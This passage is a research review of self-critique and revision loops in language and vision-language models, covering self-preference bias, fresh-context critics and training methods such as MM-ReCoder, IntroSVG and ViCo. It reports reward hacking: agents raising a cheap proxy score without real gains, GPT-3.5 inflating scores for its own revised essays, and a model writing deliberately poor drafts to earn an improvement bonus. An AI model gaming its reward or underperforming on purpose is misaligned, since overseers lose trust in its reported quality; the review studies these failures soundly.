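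A model can often recognise a finished version more easily than it can rank unfinished ones. LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) found this in *RubricRefine* with programs that had to combine several software tools. For each task, the same model wrote a list of checks, drafted a program and scored it against the checks from 1 to 10. The model revised the program until the score was 10 or it reached the revision limit, then returned the best-scoring version. Averaged over seven models, the success rate rose from 62% for single drafts to 86%, and the models did not run any program before the final attempt.

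When the models instead rated five fresh drafts without a checklist and picked the highest-rated one, success stayed at 62%. Scoring the drafts against a checklist raised it to 69%, but the two smallest open models gained nothing. Those two still reached 84% and 85% in the revision loop. Ranking five drafts requires scores that track quality across the whole scale, while the loop mainly requires a score of 10 to mean that the program is ready. But tool documentation gave these models precise things to check, and the advantage reversed when LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names in the documentation. A checklist based on a misread picture request would probably mislead a drawing agent in the same way.

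Even a measured score can be a poor guide to the best version. In a study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised code for a score that took little compute to calculate. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score improved but performance on the real task did not. An agent that keeps the drawing with the highest CLIP score runs the same risk.

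### Why a model's scores for its own work rise

A loop that relies on a model's own scores also inherits its self-bias, the tendency to rate its own work more highly than it deserves. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined this as a difference:

```
bias = average of (model's score for its own output - independent score)
```

One translation loop kept a new version only if the model scored it above the previous one. After ten rounds of translating from Yoruba into English, a human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Gemini. But GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6.

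One sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". On a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst, the human rater and GPT-4 both gave this −11. After two revisions, the translation still had rats developing diabetes. The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0.

Bias can rise even if the model doesn't favour its own work, because keeping the highest scorer also selects versions that the model happens to overrate. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 11 equally good versions would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when models chose among fresh translations. The bias of the open model Mixtral grew from 12.4 with one translation to 18.5 with 32.

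Selection can't explain all the results, though. When models paraphrased another system's translations, the quality fell but the scores the models gave didn't. This suggests the models also favored their own style of writing.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that seeing earlier versions and comments can also lead a model to overrate its revisions. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. Its scores rose well above those of human readers, whose ratings stopped rising and then fell in the last round. When the same model judged each essay without the earlier versions and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

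### Self-bias in newer models

All of those models are now old, and results from newer tests are more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared how 20 models rated their own answers and other models' answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own, three showed no clear preference, and nine favoured the others', Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly.

Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error on hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong may prefer its own answer because it doesn't know the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. This removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on mathematics problems, but most of the 11 models still favoured their own answers on a general-knowledge test.

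It makes little difference to a revision loop whether a model approves its own mistakes because it favours its own output or because it doesn't recognise them. More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues had found less bias in larger versions of Llama 2. But in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the three largest models were the best judges overall and also the most likely to stick to their own reasoning when it was wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two models trained to reason at length also overrated their own answers.

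Models seem more likely to accept a specific correction than to give their own work a low score. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave four mid-range models drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a ban on commas, each with an edit that a program had confirmed fixed the problem. Models rejected these edits to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, while models that hadn't written the drafts rejected the same edits 20.4% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. The test doesn't cover matters of taste, such as whether a redrawn face looks better.

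### A fresh context or a different critic

The simplest remedy is to have the same model write the critique in a new conversation that contains only the request and the current picture or code, so the feedback is still the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the effect by having GPT-5 write repairs for real software bugs and then rate them. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one.

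| Where GPT-5 rated its repair | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the repair | 0.89 |

When GPT-5 rated repairs in the same conversation where it had written them, it mostly overrated the faulty ones, which are the ones a critic needs to catch. In related tests on insecure code, letting a model reason more didn't consistently help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias seems to come from the conversation itself, so hiding the author's name won't remove it.

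A fresh context helps less when the task is to find every error. With Song's planted errors, described at the start, it made no significant difference when the model reviewed its work only once. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which used the same errors, Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed its work a second time in the original session. That second review had an F1 of 21.7%, clearly worse than the 28.6% for a review in a new session. This matters for a loop, in which the model critiques its work repeatedly. However, Song could not confirm that the records were the model's unedited output, so the result needs repeating.

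A fresh critic also has no record of which edits failed, so it may suggest them again. The agent can give it a short list of rejected edits instead of the whole conversation.

If a different model reviews the work, the feedback is no longer purely the model's own, and the change doesn't always help. When LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check GPT-4.1's programs, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own. In Song's later experiment with the same planted errors, a strong outside reviewer was not significantly better than the original model in a new session, and a lightweight one scored no higher. Gemini's critiques did help Qwen with TikZ diagrams, but Gemini was the much stronger model.

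Feedback based on a reference answer is the least like a model's own feedback, because the answer is an external label. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's critique with error reports from a program that had access to a correct translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correct wording. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice then rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and to −1 after the next. GPT-4 could evidently repair the translation once the reports showed where the errors were.

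## Training models to correct their own work

Training could teach a model to find and repair faults in its own pictures, whereas fresh contexts, better prompts and stopping rules leave the model unchanged. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *MM-ReCoder*) first measured how existing models revise charts, to see what such training would have to fix.

### A gain that came from repairing crashes

The task was to write Python code that reproduces a chart from an image. After the model wrote its first program, the system returned either the rendered chart or an error message and asked it to keep modifying the code. The model then reasoned and wrote a second program. It could compare its chart with the original, but it received no outside assessment of the match.

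The main score, out of 100, compares the type, layout, text and colours of the two charts. The change in the fourth column covers only charts whose code ran in both turns. The last two columns give the shares of charts that revision improved and worsened.

| Model | Code that runs (%) | Score, all charts | Change where both versions ran | Better (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 57.2 | −0.36 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
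| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 → 85.5 | 65.1 → 66.6 | −1.03 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2 → 95.5 | 80.9 → 81.3 | −0.26 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 82.9 | +0.85 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| MM-ReCoder | 92.5 → 96.5 | 83.5 → 84.8 | +0.30 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The second turn raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.5 points overall, but lowered it by 1.03 points on charts that already worked. The overall gain came from fixing programs that had failed to run. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT-4o, with no special training, improved nearly twice as many charts as it damaged, so not every model has this weakness. The bottom row shows the model that Tang and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

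### How MM-ReCoder learns to revise

The training has four steps:

1. The model learns to imitate 160,000 programs paired with their charts. This raised the score of its first drafts from 56.2 to 79.1, but it almost stopped revising. In 81.5% of second turns, it repeated its first program.
2. It then imitates 7,000 successful revisions. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote these, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the second chart scored at least two points higher than the first.
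3. The model writes one draft and then eight different revisions of it. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, trains only the revisions.
4. Finally, the model writes eight complete pairs of draft and revision, and reinforcement learning trains both turns together. The reward depends only on the revision.

Imitation alone wasn't enough. After the second step, the model repeated its program in only 2.3% of cases, but its revisions lowered the score of working charts by 0.54 points on average. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had reported a similar problem with text in 2024. According to Tang and colleagues, the 2024 study found that a model trained to imitate corrections encounters errors in use that differ from those in its training examples, and tends to fall into a fixed habit. The study's remedy, SCoRe, also used two stages of reinforcement learning, with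 rewards based on whether the final answer was correct.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide which revisions were good. MM-ReCoder uses the group-relative advantage, which compares each revision with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose four revisions earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best revision more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were.

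All the revisions in the third step start from the same draft, so differences in reward can come only from the revisions. Suppose the model instead wrote two drafts of a chart, and revision lowered one's score from 0.90 to 0.85 and raised the other's from 0.50 to 0.70. If only the final scores counted, the harmful revision would get an advantage of +1 because it started from a much better draft, and the helpful one would get −1.

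### Two rewards and a loophole

A rule-based reward compares the type, layout, text and colours of the two charts, using information that the system records as the drawing code runs. This reward can miss obvious visual faults. For example, it gave full marks to a chart with overlapping text. A second reward therefore comes from a larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which views both pictures and also scores the data, style and clarity. A small additional reward checks that the model being trained reasons before it writes code.

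The model learns different things from the two main rewards. In single-turn tests, leaving out the larger model's score lowered GPT-4o's rating of the charts from 83.7 to 78.6. Leaving out the rule-based reward lowered the rule-based score from about 84 to 78.2. The exact weights given to the rewards mattered little. Some of the improvement in the rule-based score may reflect training for the test, because the rule-based reward is also the test's main score.

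Tang and colleagues compared several ways of training the two turns, using only the rule-based and format rewards.

| Reinforcement learning | First draft | After revision | Change where both versions ran | Program repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns together | 81.8 | 83.9 | +0.21 | 46.9 |
| The same, with a bonus for improving on the draft | 66.7 | 84.3 | +10.11 | 0.3 |
| The same, with the bonus and credit for the draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | −0.03 | 55.6 |
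| Shared draft only | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 16.8 |
| Shared draft, then both turns | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 21.6 |

In the second row, the model learned to write poor drafts because improving them earned a bonus. Revision improved 87.5% of its charts compared with those drafts. A large gain between turns therefore does not prove that a model has become good at correcting itself.

The first row has the opposite fault. Tang and colleagues explain that if a model's revisions usually make working charts worse, it gets more reward by repeating its draft. Training the revisions separately first makes the model more likely to be rewarded for changing the draft. However, the model in the third row came within half a point of the best final score, even though its revisions barely improved working charts.

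Even in the finished MM-ReCoder, most of the second turn's 1.3-point gain comes from charts whose code failed on the first turn but ran on the second. At most 92.5% of charts ran in both turns, and their scores rose by 0.30 points on average, so they account for no more than 0.28 points of the gain. The score rose to 85.3 on the third turn and 86.5 on the fourth, then fell to 86.4 on the fifth.

### One model as generator and critic

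MM-ReCoder revises its code directly from the render, without writing a separate critique. *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single vision-language model to write both the drawing and the critique. The model drafts an SVG icon from a text request, scores and comments on the render, then uses that feedback to revise the code. It stops when it gives the render a score of at least 9.5 or has made three revisions.

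Wang and colleagues collected about 200,000 SVG files with descriptions. An early version of the model drafted pictures for 50,000 of the descriptions, and GPT-4o scored and criticised the drafts. The model learned to write GPT-4o's critique when shown the rendered draft, and to produce the original SVG file when given the draft and the critique. It then learned which drawing in a pair GPT-4o preferred, through direct preference optimization. This last step trained the model only on writing first drafts.

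The main measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns every generated picture and every real picture into a list of numbers. FID compares the averages of the two collections, m₁ and m₂, and their covariances, C₁ and C₂, which describe how the numbers vary together:

```
FID = |m1 - m2|² + trace(C1 + C2 - 2(C1 C2)^(1/2))
```

A lower FID means the set of generated images looks more like the set of reference images. Over three rounds, IntroSVG's FID fell from 29.76 to 28.69, 27.65 and 26.18. Its CLIP score, which measures how well the images match the requests, rose slightly from 0.2480 to 0.2529.

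FID can't measure whether revision corrected individual pictures, because a well-drawn icon of the wrong object may still resemble the collection. The test pictures also came from the same three projects as the training pictures, which favours a model that has learned their style. GPT-4o's single drafts had a worse FID (37.00) but matched the requests better (CLIP score 0.2748).

It isn't clear that the training made the loop itself more effective. When Wang and colleagues ran the same loop with models that had no such training, FID fell by 1.5 for GPT-4o, 3.2 for GPT-5 and 8.5 for Grok-4, compared with 3.6 for IntroSVG. They didn't report the loop's results for the untrained version of their own model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

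Liang and colleagues, who found in *Render-in-the-Loop* that GPT-5 often drew worse when it saw its unfinished canvas, also trained a model to draw from partial canvases. They split existing SVG files into steps and showed the model the canvas after each one, so that it learned which piece to draw next. During use, the system rejects a new piece if it changes almost no pixels or nearly repeats the previous one. The training examples contain only correct drawings, so they teach the model to use a partial render but not to repair a mistake.

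### Edits that don't follow the critique

A trained critic is of little use if the model doesn't follow its feedback when revising, as often happened with Qwen's TikZ edits. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call this a tendency to "say one thing, do another". Their model also copies charts, but it has to write a checklist of faults and planned changes before each revision.

In the first stage, the untrained model explores many sequences of critiques and edits. A separate language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each edit carries out its checklist. If this consistency score is below 0.8, the edit earns nothing, even if the chart improves. Otherwise the reward is

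```
reward = likeness to the target x (1 + 0.2 x consistency)
```

An edit with a likeness of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.944 if its consistency is 0.9, but zero if its consistency is 0.7. The researchers then take the most successful sequences, remove the steps that didn't raise the reward, and train the model to imitate the remaining steps.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning gives separate credit to the critique and the edit. The system writes eight alternative edits from the same critique and eight more without a critique. If the edits average 0.70 with the critique and 0.60 without it, and the chosen edit scores 0.75, the critique gets a credit of 0.10 (0.70 − 0.60) and the edit gets 0.05 (0.75 − 0.70). A critique that leads to no better edits than an empty one gets no credit, even if it seems sensible. This resembles the comparison with a fixed sentence in the TikZ study, but here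 it is used to train the model and not just to test it.

On the ChartMimic test, the full method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 73.3 to 81.5. The score was 76.4 without the consistency check and 77.0 without separate credit for critiques. On a harder test, removing that credit cut the share of programs that ran from 98.8% to 49.0%. The model had reached 96.5% before any reinforcement learning, so a badly assigned reward can undo earlier training.

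The source of the reward also mattered. Duan and colleagues normally measured likeness with software that matches the text, shapes, colours and layout of the two charts. When they used the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge instead, the rewards soon neared the maximum while the real scores stayed low. The trained model scored 72.3, slightly below the untrained one. On simple charts, this judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with people's, compared with 0.72 for the software.

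Both measures and the trained model became less reliable on charts with many panels. The model scored 1.2 out of 10 on figures with more than six panels. Splitting each figure into panels, copying them one at a time and joining the results raised its score to 7.6, a much larger gain than the training produced.

### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Training examples written by a strong model contain its mistakes, which differ from those a smaller model makes. *ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for educational animations, which are rendered from code by the Python library Manim. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote, reviewed and revised thousands of animations. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned all three tasks from 24,034 records of this work, including the errors and critiques.

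The small model then drafted new animations itself. Reinforcement learning trained only its revisions, using its crashes and its own critiques as starting points. For each starting point, the model wrote eight new versions. If the draft had crashed, a new version earned a reward for running, adjusted for how well it met the request. If the draft had run, the larger model compared it with the new version twice, once in each order. The new version earned +1 if it won both times, −1 if it lost both times or crashed, and 0 otherwise. Near-copies of the draft always earned 0, which removed the incentive to repeat it.

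This final stage raised the share of working animations from 88.6% to 96.6% on one test and from 92.0% to 97.0% on another, but it barely changed the quality ratings of the animations that ran. Liang and Liao also describe a revision that moved a list clear of a progress bar but pushed it past the bottom of the frame. The next revision moved the list back up, where it overlapped the bar again. The loop kept the higher-scoring version, in which the list was still cut off.

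### Training a prompt writer on its own assessments

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write image prompts in much the same way. In *PRISM*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026) first taught Qwen3-VL-8B to rewrite prompts and assess pictures. They then had it write eight prompts for each request, and a text-to-image generator made a picture from each prompt. A frozen copy of the prompt-writing model scored the pictures for agreement with the request, visual appeal and likely human preference. Training used the group-relative advantage to make the higher-scoring prompts more likely.

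The reward combines the three scores in a way that penalises the weakest one, so a beautiful picture of the wrong object can't get the full reward. Replacing this method with a plain weighted average lowered accuracy on TIFA, a test that uses questions to check whether a picture matches its request, from 91.4% to 88.1%.

| Prompt writer | TIFA (%) |
|---|---|
| None: the user's request unchanged | 76.1 |
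| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.5 |
| After learning from examples | 88.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, rewarded by an outside model | 90.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, rewarded by its own frozen copy | 91.4 |

The model's own rewards worked at least as well as an outside model's, despite the risk that it would learn to exploit its self-bias. But the difference is small, and the frozen copy had already learned its standards from outside programs that predict which pictures people will like. *PRISM* also uses several of these programs in its other tests. TIFA is a more independent test, although training also used scores based on questions about the pictures.

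The way the training examples were made could encourage over-editing. The researchers took detailed prompts from public collections and removed details, for instance shortening a prompt about three red apples on the left of a wooden table to "apples on a table". They then judged the picture made from the short prompt against the original prompt, so the model learned to treat details as missing even if the user hadn't requested them. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a fantasy castle in a forest. The model's critique is that the picture has no glowing windows, and the new prompt adds them, along with fireflies and flowers on the walls.

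*PEvolve* (2026) improves a library of written rules for rewriting prompts, without training any weights. In each round, one model rewrites 40 requests four times each, a generator makes the pictures and a judge model scores them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the attempts at each request, looks for patterns across requests and proposes changes to the rules. It tests a proposed rule on 20 new requests and may revise the rule. The updated library must then do well on a separate set of 200 requests.

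| Prompt | Infographics | General objects | Questions needing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 64.8 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Rewritten with the original rules | 80.7 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| Rewritten with the improved rules | 88.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 |

The original rules account for most of the improvement in every column. People also compared 400 pairs of pictures from other kinds of request. They preferred the picture made with the improved rules in 56% of cases and the one made with the original rules in 30%. Their preferences are useful confirmation because the judge that guided the changes also appears to have produced the test scores.

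The rules came to differ between generators. For exact object counts, the rules for Seedream 5.0 Pro favour describing each object separately, while those for Qwen-Image-2.0 favour small groups with subtotals. Neither approach would be obvious from the request alone. In most tests, one model wrote the prompts and another wrote the rules, so the feedback wasn't the prompt writer's own. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol did both and its scores still rose by 2.2 to 5.3 points, though it relied on the outside judge's scores.

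### Reflection used only during training

An agent with PEvolve's rules can write a better prompt without first looking at a picture. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already used reflection ahead of time, to produce better training examples. Its agent answers each training problem three times. If an answer fails a check, a second copy of the model, trained as a reflector, reads the answer and the feedback and tries once to correct the answer. Corrected answers that pass the check join the training set. After training, the agent works without the reflector, so reflection adds no computation when the agent is used.

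Training the agent on its own correct answers raised the share of MBPP Python problems it solved from 48.6% to 54.5%, and adding the reflector's corrections raised it to 56.4%. For text-to-image generation, the agent wrote layouts rather than prompts, specifying where each object goes. Accuracy on spatial relations was 56.1% before training, 54.5% after training on its own successes, and 58.2% with corrections added. For counting, the corrections added only 0.3 points.

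On HotPotQA, sampling up to six answers per question solved fewer training questions than making three attempts with a reflector, and it produced a weaker agent. However, the reflector had an important advantage because it was told which answers had failed.

### Where the outside information enters

Most of these systems can revise without being given the right answer, but all of them depended on outside information during training.

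| System | Outside information in training | What it has in use |
|---|---|---|
| MM-ReCoder | Original chart programs, a larger model's revisions, scores from rules and another model | The chart to copy, its own render or error |
| IntroSVG | Finished SVG files, GPT-4o's critiques and preferences | Its own render |
| ViCo | Likeness to target charts, another model's consistency checks | The chart to copy, its own render |
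| ManimCode | A larger model's programs, critiques and rewards | Its own frames or error, layout checks, documentation |
| PRISM | Existing prompts, scores from predictors of human preference | A picture from the user's request |
| PEvolve | A judge's scores, reference answers for the knowledge questions | The written rules |
| Re-ReST | Answer keys, program tests, another model's answers about pictures | The request, with tests for the Python problems |

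These systems produce their own feedback in use, even though their training relies on outside information. IntroSVG's critic, for example, works without GPT-4o, but it has learned to imitate GPT-4o's judgements, including any mistakes in them. Training a similar critic for maps or circuit diagrams would require suitable examples or a reliable judge for those pictures. The training can also take a lot of computation. MM-ReCoder's reinforcement learning took 134 hours on 160 high-end graphics processors.

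### Better revision or better first drafts?

Researchers could also have used the same outside information to train a model to draw well on the first attempt. Four of the studies report enough to separate gains in the first draft from gains from revision.

| System and measure | Untrained, first draft | Trained, first draft | Trained, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-ReCoder, chart score | 56.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
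| IntroSVG, FID (lower is better) | 71.10 | 29.76 | 26.18 |
| PRISM, predicted human preference | 21.13 | 22.46 | 22.53 |
| ManimCode, programs that run (%) | 7.0 | 64.4 | 96.6 |

For PRISM, the "first draft" is a prompt the model rewrites without seeing a picture, and the last column is for a prompt it rewrites after seeing the picture generated from the user's request. In the first three rows, better first drafts account for 92% to 95% of the total improvement.

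Tang and colleagues tested the alternative most directly by giving a second model the same starting point as MM-ReCoder but using reinforcement learning only on single drafts. Its first drafts scored 84.3, compared with 84.8 for MM-ReCoder after a revision. GPT-4o rated them 83.7 and 84.7, respectively. Learning to revise therefore improved chart quality only slightly, but it helped more with broken code. On Plot2Code, another set of charts, 97.7% of MM-ReCoder's programs ran after revision, compared with 89.4% of the other model's single drafts.

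ManimCode is the clearest case of training improving revision itself, at least for code that fails to run. On its larger test, the loop fixed 49% of the untrained model's failures, raising the share of working programs from 7.0% to 52.6%. After learning from examples, the model fixed 68% of its failures, and after reinforcement learning about 90%, assuming its first drafts stayed the same. The untrained figure is probably too high, because the loop also supplied documentation that the single drafts may have lacked. On the smaller test, the three figures were 74%, 58% and 84%, but the trained model had only 19 failures to fix.

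None of these results shows that a trained reviser would beat the same number of fresh drafts. Dou and colleagues made a similar comparison on question answering, without telling the reflector which answers were wrong. A vote among three answers and three revisions was right on 32.0% of HotPotQA questions, compared with 30.8% for a vote among six fresh answers. The difference is six questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.
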